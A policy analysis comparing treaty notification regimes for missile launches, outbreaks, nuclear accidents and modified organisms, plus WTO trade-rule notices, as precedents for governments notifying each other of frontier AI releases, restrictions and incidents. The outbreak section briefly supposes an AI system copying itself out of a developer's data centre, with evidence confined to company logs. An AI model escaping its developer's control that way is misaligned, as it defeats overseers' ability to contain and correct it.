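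A few countries outside the EU also take part in the product procedure, on weaker terms. Switzerland does so under an informal agreement, and its notices can draw comments but not detailed opinions. It notified 34 drafts from 2016 to 2020, while Austria, with a similar population, notified 258. Switzerland may write fewer rules of this kind, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. Turkey notified 74. Switzerland, Turkey, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein together commented on EU drafts four times in five years. A notification system for frontier AI among governments that share no court would start from something like the Swiss position.

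The penalty also depends on someone having a reason to sue. For AI restrictions this would usually be no problem, because frontier developers can afford lawyers to look for a missing notice. But the developers would benefit from a clerical mistake at the public's expense, which was the UK's worry about alarms. The penalty wouldn't work at all for release notices, because people would already be using the model by the time a court heard about an unnotified release.

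## Treaties that require notice of missile launches, outbreaks, accidents and modified organisms

A notice about a model release or an AI incident would report an event, and governments must already notify one another of several kinds of events. Courts can't help much here, because a judge can't undo a missile launch or an outbreak. The table describes five of these duties. The last concerns living modified organisms, which are genetically altered plants, animals and microbes that can still pass on their genes.

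| Agreement | What triggers the notice | Deadline | Who receives it | If the notice never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | Any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours before | The other country | No penalty, but the other country sees the launch |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missile and space rocket launches | Before launch, with no set number of hours | All subscribing states | No penalty |
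| International Health Regulations, 2005 version | Any event that may become an international health emergency | 24 hours after officials assess it | World Health Organization (WHO) | WHO may publish what it has learned elsewhere |
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | A nuclear accident that may matter for radiation safety in another country | "Forthwith" | Countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Talks, then possibly arbitration |
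| Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | First shipment of a modified organism for release into the importing country's environment | Before shipment | The importing country | The importer can demand that the exporting country remove or destroy the shipment |

### Missile launches

A radar crew that sees an unexpected missile has minutes to decide whether it is part of an attack. In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crew.

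The 1988 agreement covers only the missiles that the United States and Russia launch themselves. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes six short articles, under which each country gives the planned date, launch area and impact area. A notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay for bad weather needs no second message. The two countries exchange notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, whose staff test the line every two hours, even when there is no launch to report (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*).

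Neither the United States nor Russia has reported a disruption to launch notices since 1988. Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, in February 2023, but says it has kept sending the notices. New START expired in February 2026. Compliance data are mostly confidential, but neither side has accused the other of stopping, so Alberque and colleagues infer that the notices continue. That inference is reasonable, since the United States has publicly accused Russia of breaking other arms treaties.

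In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, after notifying the United States. The Kremlin said it had given about 30 minutes' warning and that the agreement hadn't required any, because the missile was of intermediate range. The notice didn't protect Dnipro, but it assured Washington that the missile wasn't heading for America, which is all a launch notice is meant to do.

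In 2000 the United States and Russia also agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their early-warning systems around the clock. A companion agreement would have extended notice to space launches and many shorter-range missiles. Talks stalled in 2001 over missile defence, funding, tax and liability, and the centre never opened.

The Hague Code of Conduct has extended launch notification to 145 states. Subscribers tell one another the general class of the missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. The Code is a political commitment, not a treaty, and even its sponsors were slow to honour it. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and suspended them in 2008, complaining that the United States wasn't complying. The United States, which had been waiting for its bilateral deal with Russia, sent its first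 notices under the Code in June 2010.

Notice before long-range missile tests and satellite launches has since become general practice, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2022), a network of European research institutes. Nobody has published the share of launches that get advance notice. Subscribers keep the notices confidential, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the Code has no mechanism to verify them. Confidentiality gives governments a reason to join, since only subscribers see the notices. A 2026 workshop counted this among the Code's benefits, according to VCDNP's *Workshop Highlights the Evolving Role of HCoC for Global Security* (2026). But it hasn't been enough to attract China, Iran, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan.

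A 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan requires at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests. Officials on both sides told Alberque and colleagues that the other had sometimes failed to give notice. The agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistan before crashing. India didn't use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the accident 48 hours later at a press conference. Some Pakistani leaders still think the launch was deliberate.

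China agreed in 2009 to exchange launch notices with Russia, but only for missiles with a range above 2,000 km that fly in certain directions. Each side may also skip the advance notice for two launches a year. This exemption would defeat the purpose of a system meant to catch every launch, but it may have made the agreement acceptable to a military that values secrecy. The two governments extended the agreement in 2020 for another ten years.

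China has no such agreement with the United States, possibly because it fears that American intelligence would learn from the notices when to watch. In September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980, but it did warn Washington and several other governments. After a separate Chinese test of a submarine-launched missile, which landed about 300 km east of Tonga, the State Department complained that it had received only a few hours' notice, with too little detail, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*. China has also left American calls on the two countries' military hotlines unanswered, a poor precedent for the planned US-China AI incident channel discussed in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

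Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow agreements between two countries last, and that broad, intrusive ones tend to fail. The agreement between India and Pakistan only partly supports this, because it has lasted without the two sides fully complying. Poor detection may explain why. American satellites and ground radars, by contrast, can detect a missile igniting on the launch pad, so Russia cannot hide a launch (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2023). A false alarm could also destroy both the United States and Russia, so the sender has as much reason as the recipient to want the notice delivered.

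A model release differs from a missile launch on this last point, because nobody is likely to mistake a new model for an incoming attack and retaliate within minutes. A developer's home government therefore gains little safety for itself by announcing a release. Another difference is that companies, not governments, release models. A model's effects also begin at release, whereas a launch is over once the missile lands.

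### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations once required governments to report only a short list of diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever. According to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, governments often failed to report even these, and other governments often imposed excessive trade and travel restrictions on those that did. The current version took effect in June 2007 and covers any event, including a chemical or radiological one, that may become an international emergency.

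National officials have 48 hours to assess a reported event and then 24 hours to notify WHO. They ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to trade or travel restrictions. They must notify WHO if at least two answers are yes. A few diseases, including smallpox and any new type of human influenza, must always be reported. If WHO hears a rumour first, it can ask the government to verify it, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply.

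WHO's most important new power came out of the SARS epidemic. If a government won't cooperate and the risk is large enough, WHO may now share what it knows, whereas under the old rules it could not alert its members without the affected country's consent. *Empowered by Information* (Ge 2025) recounts that a Canadian-run system that scans online news alerted WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China on 27 November 2002. China dismissed WHO's request for information. It confirmed an outbreak only after a second request, on 10 February 2003, and said it was under control. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, by which time hospital staff in Hong Kong, Singapore and Hanoi were falling ill.

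Compliance with the deadlines is mediocre. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2020) reports that in 2018 governments answered 39% of WHO's verification requests within 24 hours in the Americas and 67% in Europe. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* found that 13% of the surveyed national offices, which are responsible for sending the notices, had never sent one, and 5% said they had once decided against sending one. One office gave "maybe fear of its impact" as a reason. The 5% figure is likely too low, because an office that had deliberately hidden an outbreak probably wouldn't say so in a survey.

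Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, dated the stages of 347 outbreaks. Counting from the first patient's symptoms or first medical visit, the median time was 20 days to discovery, 32 days to a public report and 49 days to a WHO notice. The 24-hour duty to notify WHO starts only once officials have assessed the event, so much of this delay breaks no rule. The sample came from WHO notices, so it leaves out every outbreak that a government managed to hide.

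After the rules took effect in June 2007, outbreaks were discovered faster, but the change in public communication wasn't statistically significant. Kluberg and colleagues overstate the first result when they call it an 84% reduction in delay. Their hazard ratio of 1.84 means that, on any given day, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered than before. The improvement was larger when they used 2005 as the dividing line, two years before the rules took effect, so better internet surveillance and the memory of SARS may explain much of it. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if finding an outbreak is a technical problem and announcing it is partly a political one.

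Other studies support this. *Concealing Disease*, which covers the same years, found that delays came from unwillingness to report as well as inability. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Reporting fell after Saudi Arabia tightened vaccination requirements for pilgrims following a large outbreak in 1987. In the late 1990s, an international scheme began supplying vaccine to countries that reported, and reporting rose among those that hadn't reported before.

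Ge used 2,874 WHO outbreak reports to test whether WHO's power to publish without a country's consent affected reporting. After the reform that gave WHO this power, reports rose more for countries that vote differently from the United States at the UN than for those that vote with it. Ge argues that the United States and its allies help friendly countries during an outbreak but close their borders to others. A government that expects a travel ban has a reason to hide an outbreak, but hiding it is pointless if WHO will announce it anyway. The direction of the effect seems fairly solid, but its size is uncertain because the estimate more than quadruples when Ge allows each country its own curved trend over time. WHO may also have published more about countries that vote differently without their governments reporting more, although the result held when Ge removed reports that gave no sign of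 government cooperation.

The first reports of COVID-19 show that notification was much faster after the reform, but that a government can meet its duty to notify, or nearly meet it, and still withhold what other countries most need. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a statement about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website. WHO asked China for information on 1 January, got a reply on 3 January, about a day late, and alerted all its members on 5 January. The same steps took months in 2003. But China's reply listed 44 patients and gave no cause, and Chinese scientists who had the virus's genetic sequence in the first days of January didn't publish it until 11 January.

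Governments that report promptly can also suffer for it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the EU and the United States announced bans on travel from southern Africa. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* describes research which found that more than 30% of governments went against WHO's travel recommendations during an earlier Ebola outbreak.

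WHO's members amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments kept the 24-hour duty, added a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency", and created a committee to support compliance that cannot impose penalties. They also require WHO to help countries get vaccines and other health products in an emergency, which could give countries more reason to report. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. There is too little evidence yet to judge whether reporting has improved.

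Outbreak reporting is probably the closest precedent for AI incidents, because other governments may respond to an embarrassing report with bans. WHO's leverage is greatest because an outbreak fills hospitals, and doctors, relatives and local reporters talk about it. The precedent fails here, because if an AI system tried to copy itself out of a developer's data centre, the evidence might be a few log files that the company controlled. Even with outbreaks, information gets held up before it reaches the capital. Field epidemiologists interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* blamed political and bureaucratic obstacles as well as shortages of staff and laboratories.

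### Nuclear accidents

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms and found that the contamination had come from outside the plant. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that evening. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, and it took effect in October 1986. It now has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

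The duty to report nuclear accidents covers civilian and military facilities, though notice of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. A country must report an accident's nature, time and exact location, and then keep sending data that others need to protect people, such as the amount of radioactive material released and the weather. It decides for itself whether the release could matter for safety in another country. In April 2011, for instance, the operator of the wrecked Fukushima plant in Japan discharged about 11,500 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it hadn't had proper warning.

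Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that a compliance rate would mean little. Between accidents, the IAEA tests the system with a large exercise every three to five years. In 2025, teams from seven countries measured radiation together from the air and on the ground. The war in Ukraine has been a harder test, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said the framework "is being tested like never before" (IAEA). Ukraine has kept reporting on its plants to the agency since the 2022 invasion, but it wants the world to know the plants are in danger, so its reporting is little evidence of how an embarrassed government would behave.

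In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that doesn't occur naturally. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where the Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no country has reported an accident that would explain the cloud. The levels in Europe were harmless, so arguably no country owed a notice. Still, detection alone didn't produce an admission, even though dozens of countries had the same measurements.

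An AI incident leaves nothing like a radioactive cloud for other countries to measure. If someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), foreign governments would also have no agreed scale, like the units of radiation dose, for judging whether the theft mattered for their safety.

### Living modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in force since 2003, is the only one of these agreements in which the recipient can refuse. Before the first shipment of, say, a modified seed for planting, the exporting country must notify the importing country or make the exporter do so, with a description of the organism and a risk assessment. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receiving it to approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. The exporter can't treat silence as consent unless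 the importing country has said that shipments may go ahead after a 90-day wait.

This is a standstill, and a stronger one than the EU's, because it ends only when the importing government acts. But it applies to little of the trade, because most modified crops cross borders as grain for food, animal feed or processing, and the Protocol has a much lighter rule for those. A government that approves such a crop for use at home must inform other parties within 15 days through an online database, the Biosafety Clearing-House. This is the closest thing to a release notice in the four regimes, but it comes after the decision. More than 170 countries have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Argentina and Canada, which are among the largest growers, haven't. As with the WTO's draft product rules, nobody knows how many notices governments were required to file.

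A 2006 case in the United States suggests gaps in the Protocol. On 31 July, Bayer CropScience told the US government that it had found traces of LL601, a modified rice that no country had approved, in the commercial rice supply. Field trials had ended in 2001, so the rice had apparently gone unnoticed for years. The US government told its trading partners and the public on 18 August. Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice almost immediately, the EU demanded tests within days, and Bayer later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. The United States had not violated the Protocol, because it had never joined. The warning still had to pass from a company to its home government and then abroad, as any AI notice would, and the second step alone took 18 days.

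Requiring the importing country's consent would work badly for AI. Customs officers can stop a shipment of seed at a port, but an online model becomes available in most countries on the same day. A developer would need separate approval from each of them, and some models are replaced in less than 270 days. The comparison with modified organisms fits best for open-weight models, which anyone can download and copy. Like a plant that has spread into the wild, they are practically impossible to recall, so a waiting period makes more sense before release than after it.

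### Why some of the records are better

The 1988 agreement on missile launches has the best record, and it has every advantage: launches are visible from space, it is almost always clear when notice is required, a notice reveals little, and both sides are safer for sending it. With so few regimes to compare, it is hard to say how much each advantage matters, though the exceptions provide a little evidence.

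A narrow trigger removes honest doubt about whether an event must be reported. An official can argue about whether a strange pneumonia "may" become an emergency, or whether a leak matters for safety abroad, but not about whether an intercontinental missile was launched. A narrow trigger doesn't guarantee compliance, though. The old health rules named specific diseases, and governments still hid cases because reporting could hurt trade and tourism. Narrow triggers also miss important events, such as the BrahMos launch. Where to draw the line for AI models is a separate problem.

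Detection seems to matter more, provided that someone acts on it. Russia faced no consequences after Europe detected ruthenium. WHO can publish information about an outbreak, which could lead to travel bans, and Ge's results suggest that governments respond to that threat. Detection also depends on knowing what to look for, which is why LL601 could go unnoticed for so long.

Beyond that, whether a country gives notice depends largely on what it stands to lose. Few governments have offered rewards for notice, and the meningitis vaccine scheme is the best sign that rewards work. A country that reported an AI incident could instead expect to be harmed, since other countries might ban the model, the developer's customers might leave and rivals might learn about a weakness. Help with containing the incident, or a promise not to impose bans for a few days, would encourage reporting more than a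 stricter deadline would.

Public releases of frontier models meet these standards fairly well. They are as visible as a missile launch, they happen on a definite date, and giving other governments a day's notice would do the developer little harm if those governments kept it secret. The benefit would be uneven, because most governments would receive notices and have none to send. Models that a company uses only internally meet the standards least well, and the launch agreements offer no guidance on them because a missile launch can't be hidden inside a facility.

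## AI laws and restrictions notified so far

WTO members sent five notices specifically about AI between 2021 and September 2025, three of them in the last twelve months, according to the WTO's 2025 annual report. Stanford University's AI Index counted 204 AI-related laws passed in 39 countries from 2016 to 2024. Many of those laws only fund research or mention AI in passing, and a law that doesn't affect trade needs no notice. The two numbers therefore don't give a compliance rate, though five notices is still very few.

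The report does not list the five notifications. The EU sent the best-known one, for its AI Act, in November 2021, so members sent only one other before October 2024.

The count also leaves out AI inside ordinary products. By June 2025 members had notified more than 500 measures on digital products such as driverless cars, drones and medical software, and had raised about 50 trade concerns over them. Both figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search of ePing, with the 3,859 results sorted by hand. Members are likely to notify the WTO of a rule on the software that steers a car as a car rule, and they hardly ever notify laws about AI itself.

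### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU notified the draft on 11 November that year. The final text dates from 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. Other governments had about two and a half years to object, compared with the 60 days the TBT Committee asks for.

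The notice described rules for AI systems sold on their own or as part of a physical product, with stricter duties for riskier uses. It listed the EU's aims as consumer protection, health and safety, quality and harmonisation.

China raised a specific trade concern in March 2022, arguing that the definition of an AI system was too broad and asking the EU to drop regulators' power to see a system's source code. The EU replied that the definition had to be technology-neutral to cover future technologies, and that regulators could see source code only after a reasoned request, when they needed it to check a high-risk system. China complained in November 2022 and again in 2023 about the testing procedures and the size of the fines. The EU answered that it had modelled the penalties on existing laws such as its data protection regulation.

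The final Act went further toward meeting both of China's original points than the EU's replies did. The 2021 draft defined AI through a list of techniques, including statistical methods, which could have covered a lot of ordinary software. The final Act drops this list and defines AI systems partly by their ability to infer outputs from the data they receive. Regulators can still ask for source code, but only after trying the other ways of checking a system and finding them insufficient.

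European governments, members of the European Parliament and most of the software industry also wanted a narrower definition, and they had votes or lobbyists in Brussels, so China doesn't deserve much of the credit. The Committee's minutes don't show how much influence China had, because they mostly record questions and prepared answers, and governments settle many concerns bilaterally without publishing how.

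A bigger problem is that the notified draft had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models. EU lawmakers added those rules later, largely in response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a year after the notice. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over such models in August 2026 (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026, in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). So a foreign government that read the EU's notice in 2021 would have learned almost nothing about the part of the Act that now matters most to frontier developers.

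The EU's directive requires a member state to notify a draft again if it significantly widens the draft's scope. The TBT Agreement has no express rule like that, although members can file a "revision" when they have substantially rewritten a notified text. In October 2025 the Committee's working group on transparency discussed which type of notice members should use as a measure changes, according to SUFE's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025), a WTO news item that a Shanghai university republished. The question matters for AI laws because the technology can change greatly while a parliament is debating.

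### New rules since September 2025

At least three AI measures since the WTO's count could have added to the total. It is uncertain whether the governments notified the WTO of them, but the measures' timetables left little room for foreign comments.

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters, the US International Trade Administration advises companies to check that they comply before they launch in Korea, especially with generative AI or large-scale systems. The decree was still a draft in October 2025, when CCIA (2025), a trade association for large technology companies, asked Korea to let one clear way of labelling AI output satisfy two overlapping duties and to accept compliance with equivalent foreign rules. The government then said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted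 and apply it flexibly, according to MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The decree took effect less than four months after CCIA's comments, so if the TBT Agreement covers it, Korea could not have left the normal six months between publication and effect.

Vietnam opened its draft AI law to public comment on 29 September 2025 and closed the consultation three weeks later, on 20 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology opened consultation on Draft Law*. The bill reached the National Assembly on 27 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including design requirements for high-risk AI systems*. If Vietnam had notified the WTO on the day the consultation opened and allowed 60 days for comment, the period would have ended on 28 November. By then the ministry that wrote the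 bill would already have handed it over, though legislators could still have amended it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026 to simplify how companies and regulators apply it. An amendment that simplifies a law may still require notice, because the TBT Committee has long interpreted a "significant effect on trade" to include changes that increase imports as well as those that reduce them.

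### A treaty for goods and a technology sold as a service

The TBT Agreement covers products. A car with an AI system in it is a good, but a subscription to a chatbot hosted abroad is probably a service. Model weights that anyone can download don't fit neatly into either category. *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (고, 2026), an article by a Korean trade ministry official, argues that negotiators designed the treaty for tangible goods that stay the same, whereas AI is both a good and a service and keeps changing.

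WTO judges treat a measure as a technical regulation if it applies to an identifiable product, lays down that product's characteristics, and makes compliance mandatory. In a 2024 article in the *Journal of International Economic Law*, Marta Soprana argues that the AI Act meets all three criteria because it sets mandatory characteristics, graded by risk, for products that use AI.

The weak point is whether the Act's duties concern product "characteristics", since many of them cover how a developer builds and documents a system. In a 2014 case about seal products, the Appellate Body held that a production method counts only if it has a sufficient connection to the product's characteristics. A 2024 panel read the term more broadly when Malaysia challenged EU rules on which biofuels count as renewable. It treated being renewable as a product characteristic, although this doesn't affect how the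 fuel burns. On that reasoning, "high-risk" could also be a characteristic of an AI system. The analogy is a bit strained, because the Act often classifies a system by its use. The same model may be high-risk when it sorts job applications but not when it sorts holiday photos.

A government that is unsure whether it must notify a measure can do so anyway, as the EU did, and other members rarely object to unnecessary notifications. But a ministry that doesn't want comments from its trading partners has a respectable legal argument for not notifying.

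The services agreement doesn't fill the gap. Article III:3 requires members to inform the WTO's services council "promptly and at least annually" of new or changed laws that significantly affect trade in services, but only after introducing them and only in sectors where they have made specific commitments to foreign suppliers. Most members wrote those commitments in the 1990s, so whether one covers a chatbot can be disputed.

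Few governments use it even for ordinary services. Members filed 14 notices in the year to mid-October 2025, while the WTO's monitoring staff found 124 new measures affecting services, about a fifth of them aimed at services supplied over the internet. Not all 124 required a notice, and one notice can cover several laws, but the gap is too large for these reasons to explain much of it. Article III:5 also lets any member report another's measure to the council, so the rules have allowed a form of reverse notification for AI services since 1995.

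About 70 WTO members, including the EU, China and the United States, agreed in 2021 on extra rules for services. These call on governments to publish proposed rules on licensing and technical standards in advance and take comments, as far as practicable. This is the nearest thing to a comment round for services, but governments don't have to notify anyone, and the wording leaves them plenty of room not to publish either.

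The limit to goods was a choice. The EU's own system, which Italy's AI bill went through, covers online services too.

Decisions about a single company fall outside nearly all of these notification requirements. Buza and Vaithyanathan report that in August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings heavier duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. That probably affects more users than most national AI laws will, but it applies an existing law to one service, so there was no new rule to notify.

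### What the security exceptions excuse

Many of the most disruptive AI measures are export controls and bans, which governments justify on security grounds. The WTO's goods and services agreements both let a member take action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself whether this exception applies. WTO panels disagreed with that view in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, and in 2022, in cases about American steel tariffs and labels on goods from Hong Kong, holding that judges can at least check whether those circumstances exist. The United States appealed the 2022 rulings to an Appellate Body that no longer functions, so they have no legal effect.

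Under a separate clause, a member need not supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Article 10.8 of the TBT Agreement repeats this for product rules. A government can therefore withhold the intelligence behind a ban, and arguably the fact that a ban is coming.

But members that use the exceptions are still expected to report their measures. The services agreement requires them to inform the services council "to the fullest extent possible" of measures they take in wartime or an international emergency, and when those measures end. Members adopted a similar decision for goods in 1982, under the old trade agreement. Neither text sets a deadline, a form or a penalty, and each member judges for itself what is "possible".

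Export bans usually fall outside the TBT Agreement even without an exception, because they don't usually set product characteristics. Members should include bans on goods in the list of quantitative restrictions they owe every two years, but that is far too slow to warn anybody. The services agreement is mainly about letting foreign suppliers in. An order that stops a country's own companies from serving foreigners hardly affects that country's commitments, so Article III:3 probably wouldn't require notice of one.

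### Five restrictions in practice

| Restriction | Whom the government told first | Time between publication and effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export rule, October 2022 | The public, on release | Two weeks at most | China complained to the WTO; the US tightened the rule in 2023 |
| Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment, 2023 | The public, as a draft | Almost four months | Chinese industry objected; Japan went ahead |
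| US rule on chips and model weights, January 2025 | The public, on release | Four months for most duties | The EU objected; the US dropped the rule |
| Italy's order against DeepSeek, January 2025 | The companies | None | DeepSeek denied that European law applied |
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The developer | None | The EU objected; public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days |

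On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Parts of the rule took effect that day and the rest within two weeks. The department took public comments only after issuing the rule. American law exempts export controls from the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure, so neither US companies nor China had a right to advance warning. In December China requested WTO consultations. The US agreed to talk but maintained that WTO judges couldn't settle questions of national security. In October 2023 the department responded to the comments in a revised rule that closed loopholes, so the comments may have mainly shown officials where the gaps were.

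Japan's trade ministry published draft controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment on 31 March 2023, took comments for about a month, adopted the rule on 23 May and applied it from 23 July. Chinese industry groups sent objections, and China's commerce ministry later complained that Japan had ignored them. The comments had no obvious effect, but the episode shows that a government can give notice of a security restriction aimed at a rival without defeating its purpose. This was easier for chipmaking equipment because a factory can't stockpile years' worth of large machines in four months. Giving notice of a restriction on model weights would be riskier, because anyone with access could copy them during the comment period.

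In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued a rule that capped AI chip exports to most of the world and required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Eighteen allies were exempt from the caps, including only ten of the EU's 27 countries. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. The European Commission publicly objected the day it was announced. On 13 May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, partly because it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

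Although that reason suggests that foreign objections succeeded, a new president and heavy lobbying by chipmakers are enough to explain the decision. The four months clearly let the government change its mind before anybody had to obey. The delay was meant to give people time to comply and had nothing to do with an international duty, but it worked rather like a standstill.

Data protection regulators have been the quickest to act against foreign chatbots. On 28 January 2025, days after the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular worldwide, Italy's regulator asked the two companies behind it what they did with users' data. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January the regulator ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately and announced the order in a press release. The order didn't change any rule, so Italy had no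 draft for China to comment on.

South Korea's regulator settled directly with DeepSeek, so a notice to Beijing would have added little. New downloads stopped in South Korea in mid-February and resumed in late April, after the company changed how it handled data. Other governments, including Australia's, banned DeepSeek only from official devices. The TBT Agreement excludes specifications that governments set for their own purchases, so it would not cover those bans even if a chatbot were a product.

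The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was the most abrupt of the five. The US government wrote to Anthropic, and other governments presumably learned of the order from the company's announcement, after it had taken effect. No trade agreement clearly required the United States to notify anyone. The services agreement includes a duty to report security measures "to the fullest extent possible", but this may not apply because it concerns actions that would otherwise break the agreement.

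Secrecy explains less of the lack of notice in these five cases than one might expect. Japan published a draft, and the American chip rules were public from the first day. The Italian and Anthropic orders were quick decisions about particular companies. A government could conceivably give notice an hour or two before such an order takes effect, but it couldn't hold a comment period.

Trade restrictions are becoming more common. Between January and June 2026, the WTO (2026) counted 333 new measures that restrict trade or at least don't ease it, compared with 300 in all of 2025. Few of them concern AI directly, but a trade ministry dealing with that many has less time to argue about another country's chatbot rule.

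### The TBT Committee's work on AI

The Committee has mostly approached AI through technical standards. It planned a session for 11 November 2025 on standards for AI and machine learning, semiconductors and satellite positioning. Business and Maritime West Africa lists AI and semiconductors among the subjects of the eight thematic sessions the Committee held that year. Officials hear from experts at these sessions but don't examine any member's law. The November 2026 sessions moved on to data standards and 3D printing.

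Standards could also reduce the number of AI notices, since rules that follow an international standard need no advance notice. The main international committee on AI standards had published 31 standards by August 2024, according to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024). A year later it had published 37. If governments base their AI laws on these standards, the laws will be more alike and trading partners will have less to complain about, but they will also get less advance notice. That trade-off is reasonable for a labelling rule but less attractive for a safety test on frontier models, where governments would want to know exactly what a rival requires.

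Trade agreements outside the WTO don't offer much of an alternative. Azevedo counted five with AI provisions in 2024. Most encourage cooperation on trustworthy AI and don't create a forum where one government can question another's draft rules.

The guidelines on voluntary notices that the Committee adopted in November 2026 might lead governments to notify more AI laws. The WTO says the guidelines are meant to help members share information through notices they aren't required to send. A government could notify an AI law this way without conceding that the law is a technical regulation, which matters to officials who worry about setting a precedent for a later dispute. It could also notify a law that follows an international standard, or one whose effect on trade is too small to require notice. Other members would see these notices through a system they already use.

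Voluntary notice will work best for laws like Korea's or Vietnam's, which have a draft, a responsible ministry and no major secrets. It adds little for the EU, which notified the AI Act without waiting for guidelines. It gives the US government no new reason to notify the WTO in advance of an order like the one to Anthropic, and a government that wants to avoid questions can choose not to notify.

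## Notices that AI developers and governments already give

Governments rarely notify one another of AI laws, but AI developers already tell governments a fair amount about their models. Some must tell the European Commission about a powerful model while they are still training it, and others let American or British officials test models before release. None of the arrangements below requires the recipient to tell another country.

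| System | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | What foreign governments learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" | Two weeks after the developer knows the model will qualify | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Names on a list of such models |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Putting such a model on the EU market | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | The Commission's AI Office | None of its own | A published summary, in some cases |
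| California's SB 53 | Releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model | By release | The public | Up to $1 million per violation | What the company publishes |
| US review framework (voluntary) | Planned release of a highly capable model | 30-day review before release | National security agencies | None | Nothing routinely |
| UK testing (voluntary) | Agreement with the developer | Usually before release | AI Security Institute | None | Results the institute publishes |
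| China's filing system | Offering generative AI to the public in China | Before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | Warnings or suspension | Names of services that passed |

### Before a release

The EU probably gets the earliest notice of new models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, so they may notify the Commission months before launch. But the trigger is the amount of computing, so a notice doesn't have to include a release date.

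Companies can use the 2025 Code of Practice to show they comply with the Act. Developers that sign it also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025. The AI Office doesn't license models, so a developer can launch without waiting for an answer.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if their governments have signed confidentiality arrangements with it. The EU therefore already has a legal basis for passing release notices to countries such as Britain or Japan.

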